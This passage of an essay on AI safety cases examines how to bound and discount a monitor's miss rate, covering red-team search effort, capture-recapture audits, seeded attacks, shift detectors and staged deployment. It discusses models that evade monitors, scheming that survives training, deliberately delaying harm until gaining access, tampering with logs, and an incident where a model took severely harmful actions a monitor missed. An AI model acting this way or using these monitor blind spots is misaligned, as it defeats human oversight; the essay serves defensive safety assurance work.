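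Full worst-case claims are rarely useful for monitors that rely on machine learning, because there is almost always some dangerous input that the monitor would miss. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* describes how researchers deal with this in AI control, the study of safety measures that should work even if an AI model is trying to subvert them. In an early control experiment, some of the harmful code got past every safety measure. The researchers measured how often this happened rather than concluding that the measures were worthless.

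In such tests, a red team (people who look for weaknesses in a system) may study the general range of tasks and plan for as long as it likes, but it can't see the specific tasks on which the model will have to carry out the plan. This supports a limited-knowledge claim, which gives the attacker generous room to plan but sets stricter conditions for carrying the plan out.

### Accidents, persistent misusers and evasive models

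How much to discount a monitor's accuracy depends on who or what produces the dangerous cases.

Some bad behaviour is accidental, meaning that nobody is trying to avoid the monitor. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the four incidents described earlier, but its offline pipeline would probably still have missed the one involving Mythos 5. For accidents, an average-case claim is appropriate, with the same discount as for ordinary distribution shift.

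If a developer corrects every behaviour that a monitor flags, the behaviours that remain are increasingly the ones it misses, even if nobody intends this selection. Redwood Research similarly argues that training against scheming, where a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, may remove the incompetent schemers and leave the competent ones.

Human misusers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, the probability of at least one success is 10% after ten attempts, 50% after 69 and 95% after 300. Banning users early helps, but not against a large group. A user who gets five attempts before a ban has a 4.9% chance of success, but among 100 such users, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Anyone who succeeds can then reuse or publish the method, and the 1% figure no longer applies to people who have read about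 it. For misuse, an assessor therefore needs to know how many attempts people can make and how quickly the developer would find out about a shared method.

A model that acts to avoid detection may get very few attempts, because one confirmed flag could end its deployment. But it may know a great deal about the monitor before it starts. According to Redwood Research, the model's training data may include published work on safety measures, the company may train it on details of internal systems so that it can do its job, and it may notice the effects of some measures directly. Several copies of the model might also follow the same plan, in which case the monitor's misses would not be independent.

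The discount for such a model depends mostly on how much information it has and how well it can use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses this in its misalignment section. The first claim there is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, points out that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in models' reasoning and logs, and concludes that current AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. The known incidents support this conclusion less than they appear to, because a well-hidden incident would not be among them. Rein also warns that records of an agent's actions help only if the agent can't tamper with them. If it can, the monitor's miss rate is irrelevant because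 the problem is coverage.

### What a failed search for weaknesses shows

Random sampling is a poor way to test a monitor against someone who selects cases, so developers ask red teams to search for weaknesses. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the red team's attempts are not a random sample of what the monitor will face in deployment.

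Suppose a red team searches for 1,000 hours and finds nothing. Assume that searchers like these find a weakness at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of finding nothing in 1,000 hours is exp(−1000*λ*), and it equals 5% when *λ* is about 3/1,000. This is the rule of three again, with hours in place of test cases. At 95% confidence, similar searchers would need at least 333 hours on average to find a weakness. If attackers spend *A* hours in total, the chance that they find one is at most 1 − exp(−3*A*/1000):

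| Total hours that attackers spend | Upper bound on their chance of finding a weakness |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% |

The failed search is good evidence that a lone attacker with only a weekend to spend wouldn't find a weakness. It can't rule out that a second search of the same length would succeed, and 10,000 users who spend six minutes each put in the same 1,000 hours. The search bounds the chance of finding a weakness with a given amount of effort, but it doesn't give a miss rate. Once someone has found a weakness, the miss rate for anyone who uses it may be close to 100%.

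The bound also applies only to searchers similar to those who produced it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared random with expert-guided searches for ways round AI models' safeguards. Expert guidance raised the success rate from 6% to 77% on one model and from 2% to 46% on another, so an assessor relying on the random search would have underestimated experts' success rate by a factor of 12 or more. The random search still ranked the models sensibly, since neither method found a broadly effective attack on the two models with the strongest safeguards. For those two, Timm and colleagues report a lower bound on an attacker's costs and caution that the result does not guarantee security.

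Assuming a constant rate is a further simplification. The rate may rise over time as searchers learn from their failures, so a search that stops early may end before progress begins. The rate may also fall if searchers try the easy ideas first and none of them work.

An assessor who reads that a red team found nothing in a given number of hours needs to know how the team counted the hours and what it would have accepted as a success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) asked red-teaming participants to report their own development time, which can leave the amount of effort uncertain. It counted a response as a success if the response scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Both choices are reasonable, but a method whose responses reliably scored 40% as well would have counted as a failure, even though it might be of some use to someone trying to misuse the model.

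Developers make these choices differently. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, and recommends standard reporting of how easily people can bypass them. It also recommends that companies report on each major deployment configuration separately, since the same model may run with different safeguards on different platforms. Failing to find a bypass in one configuration is little evidence that a configuration with weaker safeguards is secure.

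### A safety case based on effort

The main quantity in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues is search effort, measured as the time a misuser would have to spend getting around the safeguards. The safety case doesn't use an average miss rate. The misusers are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt to cause large-scale harm counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

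The developer first measures how long members of a red team take to get answers to a set of harmful requests, which they can try in any order. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and plots a curve for each person of requests fulfilled against time spent. When an account would have been banned, the developer leaves it open and adds the time people need to get a new one, which it measures in a separate test.

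The developer then converts effort into risk. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant would make *Q* useful requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes *E*(*r*) days, the novice has the same chance of success after

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days

as an unguarded assistant would have given after *r*/*Q* days. Some novices will give up before then.

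For example, suppose a novice who makes two requests a day has a 10% chance of success after 60 requests, which take 30 days. If the safeguards add half a day per request, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same 10% chance. If ten novices a year would persist for 30 days but only two would persist for 60, the expected number of successes falls from 1 a year to 0.2. This example ignores people who succeed earlier or carry on for longer, but the full model includes them by integrating over time. The developer then multiplies the expected number of successes by the expected damage per success and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

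To conclude that the risk stays below a threshold, the developer needs all of these premises:

1. The assistant can push risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one known path to harm.
2. The test requests represent that path, and the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones.
3. Red-team members are more capable on average than individual novices, with at least equal resources and a real incentive to succeed. The developer hires people for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them for successes and gives them no shares in the company.
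4. The conversion from effort to risk errs on the side of caution. It makes six assumptions, such as that attempts are independent of one another. Clymer and colleagues say that some of these are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.
5. The red team keeps searching after release, including on social media and black markets, and the developer restores safety within a month of learning that risk is heading over the threshold.
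6. If the safeguards suddenly stopped working, risk would take more than a month to reach the threshold. In a simulation with example numbers, it took three months.
7. The developer keeps the safeguards in place.

This is a better use of red-teaming than quoting a miss rate, because it compares the effort a search took with the effort misusers will make. It also doesn't require the safeguards to be unbeatable.

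The third premise is weaker than it may seem because it compares averages, and a large population of users can include a few people who are better or luckier than anyone on the red team. The fifth premise is meant to deal with this, since the red team can pick up methods that other people publish or sell. But the month begins only when the developer learns of the problem, so it never starts if a misuser finds a method and keeps it private. The developer then has only the red team's measured effort to rely on.

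Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen within days. They also call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Conservative choices can account for this uncertainty, but too many of them risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

The argument would be difficult to adapt to a model that acts to avoid detection. A novice may give up after a month, but there is no obvious reason why an AI agent would. A developer can hire people who are better than novices at evading safeguards, but it may not be able to find a red team that is better at this than its newest model. Clymer and colleagues exclude the possibility that the model behaves deceptively during the evaluation, partly because language models in 2025 did not appear able to do this reliably. A developer would have to recheck that premise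 for each new model.

### Harsh tests and mild tests

A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on how hard the red team tries. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23.0% depending only on how they produced the test cases. They reached the high figures only after several weeks of limited success.

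A developer with both figures has to decide which one belongs in the safety case. Griffin and colleagues call the missing step a legitimacy argument, an explicit argument for why test results support a conclusion about deployment. They say developers rarely spell one out. One common legitimacy argument is that the monitor should do at least as well in deployment because the tests were conservative, meaning the testers made choices that should raise the miss rate.

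Griffin and colleagues think that this argument fails in one of two ways. If the test is very harsh, the monitor may do badly, and the developer can dismiss the result as unrealistic. The monitor may do well on a milder test, but it is then hard to show that the test was conservative.

Developers sometimes have good reason to dismiss a harsh result. Redwood Research gives an example from its own field, in which researchers assumed that an AI would attack at the best possible rate. The researchers needed a complicated numerical optimisation on specialised hardware to find that rate, and Redwood's essay calls it basically absurd to think that an AI could do the same in its head. But if a developer can dismiss any bad result after seeing it, its monitor can't fail the test.

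More effort does not fully solve the problem with mild tests. Constructed cases can contain traces of how they were made, which may make the monitor more or less likely to flag them, and real cases can have features no tester thought of. Griffin and colleagues know of no published test that had reproduced the feature that misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident, where the model was not trying to evade anything. So a monitor that passes testing by a determined red team may still miss an accident. A true worst-case claim would cover accidents, because it covers every case, but a failed search covers only the kinds of case the searchers tried. Griffin and colleagues add that even if no other feasible way of producing test cases would have changed the measured rates, those rates might still not bound the real rate.

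A safety case can err on the side of caution by assuming that the monitored model is a well-informed, strategic opponent. Redwood Research argues that safety measures that work against such an opponent would also be enough against a less capable one. Cryptographers follow a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, and design systems to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key. A developer that assumes a strong opponent doesn't have to establish how much its model knows or how well it plans, which is hard to measure when the model might hide its abilities. The developer also has less room to choose the most flattering of several weak experiments. If it and its reviewers agree on the assumed opponent before the test, a bad result is difficult to dismiss afterwards.

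This reply answers the dismissal of harsh tests fairly well, but Redwood Research itself has become less enthusiastic about these assumptions because AI companies consider such a strict standard too costly and seem unlikely to adopt it. The reply does less to address the difference between test cases and real ones. More knowledge and planning time make an opponent stronger, but they don't make the test cases more realistic, so a safety case still needs a separate legitimacy argument to cover that difference.

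Some safety cases hold under either miss rate. With the 95% coverage and 80% follow-up from the earlier example, monitoring stops 76% of dangerous actions if the miss rate is 0.2%, and 59% if it is 23%. If the safety case needs monitoring to stop half of them, both rates are good enough and nobody has to settle which test was more realistic. If it needs 70%, only the mild test supports it, and the developer has to explain why the harsh one doesn't apply. Even when half is enough, the 23% is only the highest miss rate that one team found. Monitoring would still stop half of dangerous actions at a true miss rate of up to 34%, so the developer has to argue that a better search would not have found a higher rate than that.

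## Evidence from deployment that can reduce the discount

Once a monitor is deployed, its developer can gather evidence on real cases and no longer has to argue that constructed cases resemble them. Reviewers see the monitor's false alarms, but its misses are hard to find because they are among millions of transcripts that nobody reads.

One of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. The wider scan that followed narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents rules out only miss rates above 53% at 95% confidence, and this assumes the four were typical of the incidents the scan was meant to find.

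Fraud analysts have a milder form of this problem. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for true labels a "blind period". For fraud, it usually ends after days or weeks, when cardholders report charges they didn't make, but it may never end for sabotage that nobody notices.

### Reading what the monitor passed

Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts can leave a monitor's recall very uncertain, even if reviewers find nothing dangerous. If they read 10,000 of 10 million unflagged transcripts and find no dangerous ones, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the dangerous share, or 3,000 misses in total. If the monitor caught 40 real events over the same period, its recall could be as low as 40/3,040, or 1.3%.

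To show that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to rule out five or more misses. They would need to read about 4.5 million of the 10 million transcripts without finding a miss. If there were five misses, the probability that all of them were in the unread 55% would be 0.55^5, or about 5%.

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on transcripts that scored just below the threshold, but if they find none, they have weaker evidence that misses are rare. Suppose there are 200 misses, half of them among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 10,000 would contain, on average, 0.2 misses. Splitting the sample equally between the top 100,000 and the rest raises this to about 5. But if reviewers find no misses, the upper bound on misses is about 5,900 with the split sample, compared with 3,000 with the random one, because they have read fewer of the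 low-scoring transcripts.

Audits of discarded material work well when the relevant events are common. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in AI compilers, used an automatic filter to pick out relevant bug reports, then had two people check a sample of the rejects. They found 4 relevant reports in the sample, which implied about 45 among all the rejects. The filter had kept 264 relevant reports, so its estimated recall was about 85% (95% interval: 70% to 95%).

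Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a miss. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators judged whether AI models had quietly replaced a faulty tool result with the true value. They agreed on 24 of 42 events, not much better than chance. One annotator flagged ten events as missed by the automatic detector, but in eight of them the model had only rerun the tool, which the study's definition excluded. An audit's count of misses is therefore hard to trust without a written definition of a miss and a second reviewer.

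### Estimating recall from two detectors

A developer can estimate the monitor's recall in deployment by comparing it with a second, separate way of finding dangerous events. Suppose the monitor catches 40 real events, and an audit done without using the monitor's flags finds 20, of which 16 are among the 40. If the audit's 20 are a fair sample of all the events, the monitor's recall is about 16/20, or 80%, and the total number of events is about 40/0.8 = 50. The monitor and the audit found 44 different events between them, so both missed about six.

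Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate unreported cases of disease. *Hepatitis A surveillance* applies it to two reporting systems, with a small-sample correction that would put the total here at 49.6. The correction does little to reduce the uncertainty. An exact 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 56% to 94%.

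The method assumes independence: the audit is as likely to find an event the monitor missed as one it found. Suppose there are 50 more events that neither can detect. The counts of 40, 20 and 16 don't change, so the estimated recall stays at 80%, but the true total is 100 and the true recall is 40%.

Disease and injury registers often violate this assumption. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian workplace deaths, gives the example of a doctor who is more likely to record a death as work-related once the police and labour inspectors know about it. Cases in one register then tend to be in the other, so the estimated total is too low. A second language model that reads the same transcripts as the monitor will probably miss the same kinds of cases.

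A third source can help detect dependence between two others. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three, though only one study in its review did. Adding sources cannot reveal events that leave no trace in any of them. For AI agents, network logs or complaints from outsiders are probably better second sources than another reading of the transcripts, because they record the effects of an agent's actions.

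Shared blind spots usually make recall look too high, so a low estimate is more informative than a high one. If only 5 of the audit's 20 events were among the monitor's 40, the estimate would be 25%, and any events that both missed would make true recall even lower. The developer also has to record how thoroughly the audit searched. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) counts the errors that reviewers add as a detector's misses only if the search was documented and sufficiently complete.

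### Seeded cases in live traffic

Real dangerous events may be too rare to support any of these estimates. A developer can instead insert constructed cases into live traffic without telling reviewers which cases are constructed. This tests coverage, recall and follow-up together as they currently run, which an offline test does not.

Seeding still needs a legitimacy argument, because the cases are ones that the team thought of.

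The surrounding transcript can also distort the result. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in transcripts of AI agents and tested AI judges on them. For 200 of these faults, one judge received the same text as for the clean original, so it could not have detected them. Its recall still ranged from 34% to 76% across the types of fault, because it flagged many of the clean originals too. A judge that used the same model but read every step flagged all 200 and none of 100 clean runs. Developers should therefore run the monitor on both the seeded and clean versions of each transcript and report the difference in flag rates. A monitor that rarely raises false alarms is less prone to this error, unless the team plants its cases in transcripts that already look suspicious.

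Seeded and real events also need separate records. According to AI News, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over roughly five months, many of them from the company's own red-teaming. A two-detector estimate that included all 1,000 would measure recall partly on attacks the company wrote.

### Retests on past incidents

Past incidents are real, so nobody has to argue that they are realistic test cases. Retesting a monitor on them can also expose a weakness that constructed cases missed, as Anthropic's retest of its offline pipeline did. But few incidents are known, and a retest can't include those that nobody noticed.

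Deployment incidents also come from earlier models. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulations generalise, but if the rate of misbehaviour changed this much between models, its form may have changed too, and a monitor that catches the old form may miss the new one.

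A developer that improves its monitor after a failed retest can't fairly test the improvement on the same incident. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents that modify themselves, requiring a fresh sample once an audit result has shaped a change. Missing a known incident is still a serious problem, but passing a retest is best treated as a minimum requirement, because a monitor that catches every known incident may only have learned from them.

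### Trial operation before reliance

A developer can run a monitor on live traffic for some weeks before relying on it in a safety case, using other safeguards in the meantime. The trial measures the false alarm rate, the reviewers' workload and the share of traffic that reaches the monitor. Solozobov notes that large payment processors routinely run new fraud models in parallel like this, but that the practice has no known error rates.

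In a trial where the monitor only records its verdicts, analysts can also use later events to check whether a flag was right. This is harder once the monitor can block actions, because its decisions then change what happens next. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a self-driving car that brakes. A safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad would log the software version and full input for every decision, and determine the correct answer without using the monitor's score.

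With a car, later events usually reveal misses as well as false alarms. But an agent that quietly weakens a safety experiment may leave no noticeable sign, so even a long trial of a monitor gives much more evidence about false alarms than about recall.

Trial operation also has a circular problem. Only large-scale deployment can resolve the remaining uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes this problem for cars.

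### Detecting a change in the traffic

Shift detectors need no labels. They compare recent traffic, or the monitor's scores on it, with an earlier reference and raise an alarm when the two differ too much.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such a detector on four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each of the 800 runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different, mostly harmful collection. The detector measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores and that of its scores at the start of the run.

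In 86.8% of runs, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without the change. The other runs failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. With the 100-score window, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. The mean for each combination of classifier and shift ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts.

When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a more realistic mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the detector on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A developer should therefore calibrate a shift detector on its own live traffic.

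As Leong makes clear, these figures measure the detection of changed scores, not of lost accuracy. The prompts went from harmless to mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have scored them very differently and set off the alarm.

The converse is more worrying for a safety case. Leong also tested 22 attacks that one of the classifiers had scored as safe. The detector for that classifier missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. This was partly because there were so few attacks, since the detector also missed most of the shifts on a classifier that scored the same attacks as dangerous. But a detector that uses only a monitor's scores cannot detect missed attacks that the monitor scores the same as harmless traffic.

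A quiet detector is weak evidence that the old accuracy figure still holds, for three further reasons:

- Dangerous cases may be too rare to affect the distribution. Leong's main detector needed shifted prompts to make up about 20% of traffic before it caught the change 80% of the time. In a simulation, a method that accumulates small deviations got this down to 4%, with a delay of about 930 prompts. Sabotage in one transcript out of 100,000 is far below either level.
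- The correct labels may change while the inputs stay the same. Solozobov injected several kinds of drift into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of indirect indicators caught every change in the inputs, but no concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.
- The reference usually comes from early deployment. If that traffic already differed from the validation data, the detector can stay quiet indefinitely while the validation figure is wrong.

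An alarm is more useful because it gives the developer a reason to collect fresh cases and measure recall again, though it doesn't show that recall has fallen.

### Extending deployment in stages

Developers often release a system on a small scale, watch it, and extend the release if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calls this "confidence bootstrapping". It uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how large an extension a record of safe operation supports, with self-driving vehicles as the example.

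Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no fault that could cause a serious accident, and the system has run for a month without such an accident. The most pessimistic prior assigns the other 10% to a failure rate that gives the system a 69% chance of getting through that month without an accident, but only a 16% chance of getting through the next five. After the clean month, the probability of a fault falls from 10% to 7.1%. A faulty system has an 84% chance of an accident in the next five months, so the overall risk is about 6%. The assessor can therefore be 94% confident in five more months of safe operation at the same scale, compared with 90% before the system had run.

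When usage grows, the same amount of operation takes less calendar time. If a fleet has grown linearly from zero and continues to do so, five times its past operation will take √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45 times as long as the past operation did. The table gives the initial confidence needed to be 95% sure of no accident.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Calendar time under steady growth, as a multiple of time so far | Initial confidence needed |
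|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 93% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 95% |

For a hundredfold extension, the assessor must be about 95% sure at the start, so the clean record contributes almost nothing. A sudden expansion also reduces confidence quickly. In one of the paper's examples, a fourfold increase in production after five years cuts the period of supported operation from 7.2 years to 4.5.

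The method requires the system, its use and the mix of demands to stay the same, and one accident wipes out the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident that a complex self-driving car has zero faults. They suggest using confidence in a very low failure rate instead, which works much the same way over short periods. An AI developer would also need that version, and whenever it replaced the model, it would have to start again or argue that the change was harmless.

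A clean record is also weaker evidence for a monitor than for a car. If the agents never attempted anything dangerous, the record supports a claim about the whole system but contains no information about the monitor's recall. The record can also look clean because the agents did attempt something dangerous and nobody noticed.

Rare harm may not appear until the system is in wide use. An event with a 0.1% chance per month in a pilot would happen about once a month at a thousand times the scale, and a month without incidents in the pilot would hardly help distinguish that system from a safe one. The calculation correctly supports only small extensions, so it is little help to a company that wants to go from a pilot to general release in one step.

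The method fails if a model deliberately delays harm, because the calculation assumes the same failure rate at every stage. Suppose the 10% doubt is that the model would behave well until it had wider access. Such a model would get through the pilot every time, instead of 69% of the time, so the clean month leaves the doubt at 10%. If the next stage gives the model that access, the assessor can claim at most 90% confidence, however long the pilot lasted.

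Staging can still limit the damage from a first failure by exposing fewer users or systems. Lonkar recommends this kind of bounded release for updates to AI agents, but points out that restoring an earlier version can't undo everything the agent has done.

### When evidence should expire

Some events should end reliance on an accuracy figure straight away, until the developer has retested or shown that the change doesn't matter:

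- The developer changes the monitor's model, instructions or threshold.
- A new model replaces the monitored one, or the existing model gets new tools or permissions.
- The company changes its rules about which actions are dangerous.
- Somebody publishes or sells a way past the monitor.
- The developer uses the test cases to improve the monitor.

Expired evidence may still deserve partial credit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give it partial credit when driving conditions change, but they assume that the vehicle itself is unchanged and leave software updates to future work. To do the same for a new AI model, an assessor would have to believe that its misbehaviour is no harder to catch than the old model's, which is difficult to defend if the new model is more capable.

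Evidence also needs a time limit, because traffic can change without anyone noticing. Solozobov includes freshness in a score for how well the evidence supports decisions about a fraud model. In simulation, the score falls the longer labels take to arrive, even without drift, and it falls fastest under concept shift. But Solozobov has not validated a threshold for action, so the score does not provide a standard expiry date.

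A developer can set its own limit with a rolling test. If it seeds 25 attacks a week and counts only the last 12 weeks, it always has 300 recent cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate stays at 1% as long as the monitor misses none of them. If the miss rate jumps to 10%, there is a 93% chance of at least one miss in the first week. If it jumps to 2%, the chance is 40% in the first week and 87% within four weeks. The limit works only for kinds of attack the developer knows how to seed.

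Evidence that a monitor failed should count for longer than evidence that it worked. After an update, earlier clean tests no longer show that the monitor works, but a known miss is still a reason to doubt it until the developer has fixed the weakness and tested the fix on new cases of the same kind.

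## How to state the discount in the safety case

Once a developer has a bound on the monitor's miss rate and some idea of how far to trust it, there are broadly four ways to state the discount in the safety case. The developer can claim credit only for the conditions it tested and restrict use to them, claim a lower accuracy than it measured, count the test only as supporting evidence, or rebuild the case so that it holds even if the monitor fails. Whichever it chooses, the developer first has to write down what it doubts.

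### Assurance deficits and defeaters

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that rules out complete confidence. It argues that safety cases usually mix reasons why the system is safe with reasons to trust the evidence, which makes the documents long and their weak points easy to miss. It recommends writing two separate arguments. The safety argument covers only the hazards and what controls them. The confidence argument attaches to individual steps of the safety argument and explains why a sceptic should accept each one.

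With the 300 transcripts, the step that matters is the inference from the test result to the claim about deployment. Hawkins and colleagues would ask the developer to show that the test is trustworthy and appropriate. Showing that it is trustworthy means checking things like the labels and the monitor's version, while showing that it is appropriate means explaining why results on constructed transcripts are evidence about real ones. The legitimacy argument belongs in that explanation. Hawkins and colleagues note that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, which is true here because a developer can recheck 300 labels but can't inspect attacks that nobody has made yet.

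Some deficits will remain, and for each one the confidence argument has to show either that serious counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or that the safety argument doesn't depend much on the gap. One of the paper's examples is an insulin pump that may no longer match its design documents because a patient has altered it. The paper gives both kinds of answer, noting that there are no reports of patients tampering with pumps and that the pump's own checks would probably reveal tampering. A lack of reports is a poor answer for a monitor, because missed sabotage rarely gets reported. Making the safety case depend less on the monitor is more promising.

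Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, treats doubts as defeaters, meaning specific reasons to reject a claim or a step in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that assessors must deal with every defeater before they calculate confidence. They can either refute it or show that its risk is negligible and accept it as a residual doubt. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim above it, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

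The possibility that real attacks differ from the constructed ones is a defeater for the claim that the monitor misses at most 1% of attacks in deployment, and the risk it poses is not negligible. Under these rules, a developer who can't refute it has to change the system or the claim. Keeping the 1% figure and listing the problem as a limitation would not be enough.

### No credit outside the tested range

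Safety engineers already apply a version of this policy to machine learning in cars and medical devices. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) have developers describe the operating environment first and derive their data requirements from it. The data must match that environment, cover its variations, carry accurate labels and have a suitable balance of cases. The people who collect the final test data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they hide the data from the model's developers.

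The guidance gives the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find that the data contain no 40 mph sign in light rain, half hidden, in the early morning. Full coverage is rarely possible, so the developer has to explain why each gap is acceptable.

The restriction still applies after release. If a pedestrian detector is only for daylight, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, using the AMLAS process, which produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

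A developer could define a similar range for its agent monitor by agent model, tools, type of task and transcript length. A session outside the range would pause until a person approved it. Four lengths, six types of task, five sets of tools and ten kinds of attack make 1,200 combinations, so 300 transcripts would cover at most a quarter of them. But the developer would know which combinations it had tested, and it wouldn't have to guess how far accuracy falls outside the range. A length limit alone would have kept the attention probe in the Gemini study from being used on the long inputs where it missed 88% of attacks.

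Unlike a car, which can measure light, a company can't measure how an unknown attack differs from the tested ones. In the Mythos 5 incident, nobody had anticipated the feature that lowered the monitor's flag rate, so nobody would have thought to exclude it. An agent trying to evade the monitor can also stay within the range. The policy would also make a general-purpose assistant less useful, because its users expect it to handle almost anything. Habli and colleagues use AMLAS only for models with a specific purpose and give general-purpose models a separate argument. A monitor often has a specific purpose, but the traffic it reads may come from a general-purpose model.

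### A reduced number

A developer could instead replace the 1% with a higher figure, such as the 10.9% that follows from a 10% doubt about relevance. Reviewers can then compare the figure with the limit the safety case requires and see which assumption affects it most. A discount stated in words is easier to misunderstand. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, but also the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numbers that understated the risk.

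The developer can include the discount in the claim's number ("the chance of a miss is at most 10.9%") or attach a confidence level to the claim ("we are 90% confident that the monitor misses at most 1%"). Most of the dispute over numbers concerns confidence levels, which assessors assign to each part of the argument and combine with a formula.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such schemes and found implausible results from nine. In an example from one scheme, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When they cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. This is implausible because someone with almost no confidence in the hazard list should not be 86% sure that the system is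 safe.

Another of their counterexamples is closer to the problem of testing monitors. A system had 21 hazards, and the evidence for one of them was very poor. The scheme still gave the safety claim a score of 0.77 out of 1. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, the score dropped to 0.08. A developer who averaged over kinds of attack could similarly raise the average by splitting an easy kind into many.

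Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these schemes use one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, an assessor with 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would reject the argument before calculating anything. If the assessor calculated anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula would multiply the 90% by 0.1% to give 0.09%. They consider the relabelling problem contrived, because a sensible division into parts is rarely arbitrary. Their formula also weights each part by its share of the risk, so splitting one part into ten need not change the total.

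This works for extreme cases but less well for middling ones. An assessor who is 75% sure that a test is relevant must still decide, without help from the formula, whether that is enough to accept the step. Graydon and Holloway also wanted evidence that different assessors get similar results and that low confidence goes with more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no such evidence for their new method, and present the method as a supplement to logical review. Graydon and Holloway answer the argument that assessors need some number by saying that an untested number can be riskier than a judgement in words because readers trust it more.

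Barrett and colleagues tried the calculations on part of a safety case for AI cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. To reach 95% confidence in this claim alone, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components, which they thought would be extremely difficult to achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending the two formulas behind this result for general use, because the confidence they produce falls as the argument gets longer, largely regardless of its structure. But they say that multiplying is right in this example, because each step depends on the one before. With illustrative confidences of 48% in detecting the attack, 81% in revising the safety case and 56% in removing the model, the product is 22%.

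Barrett and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence with techniques like Assurance 2.0 as AI becomes more capable, because doing so improves the safety case even when the resulting numbers aren't credible. They also call for standard guidelines for these assessments, and for people outside the company to search the safety case for flaws.

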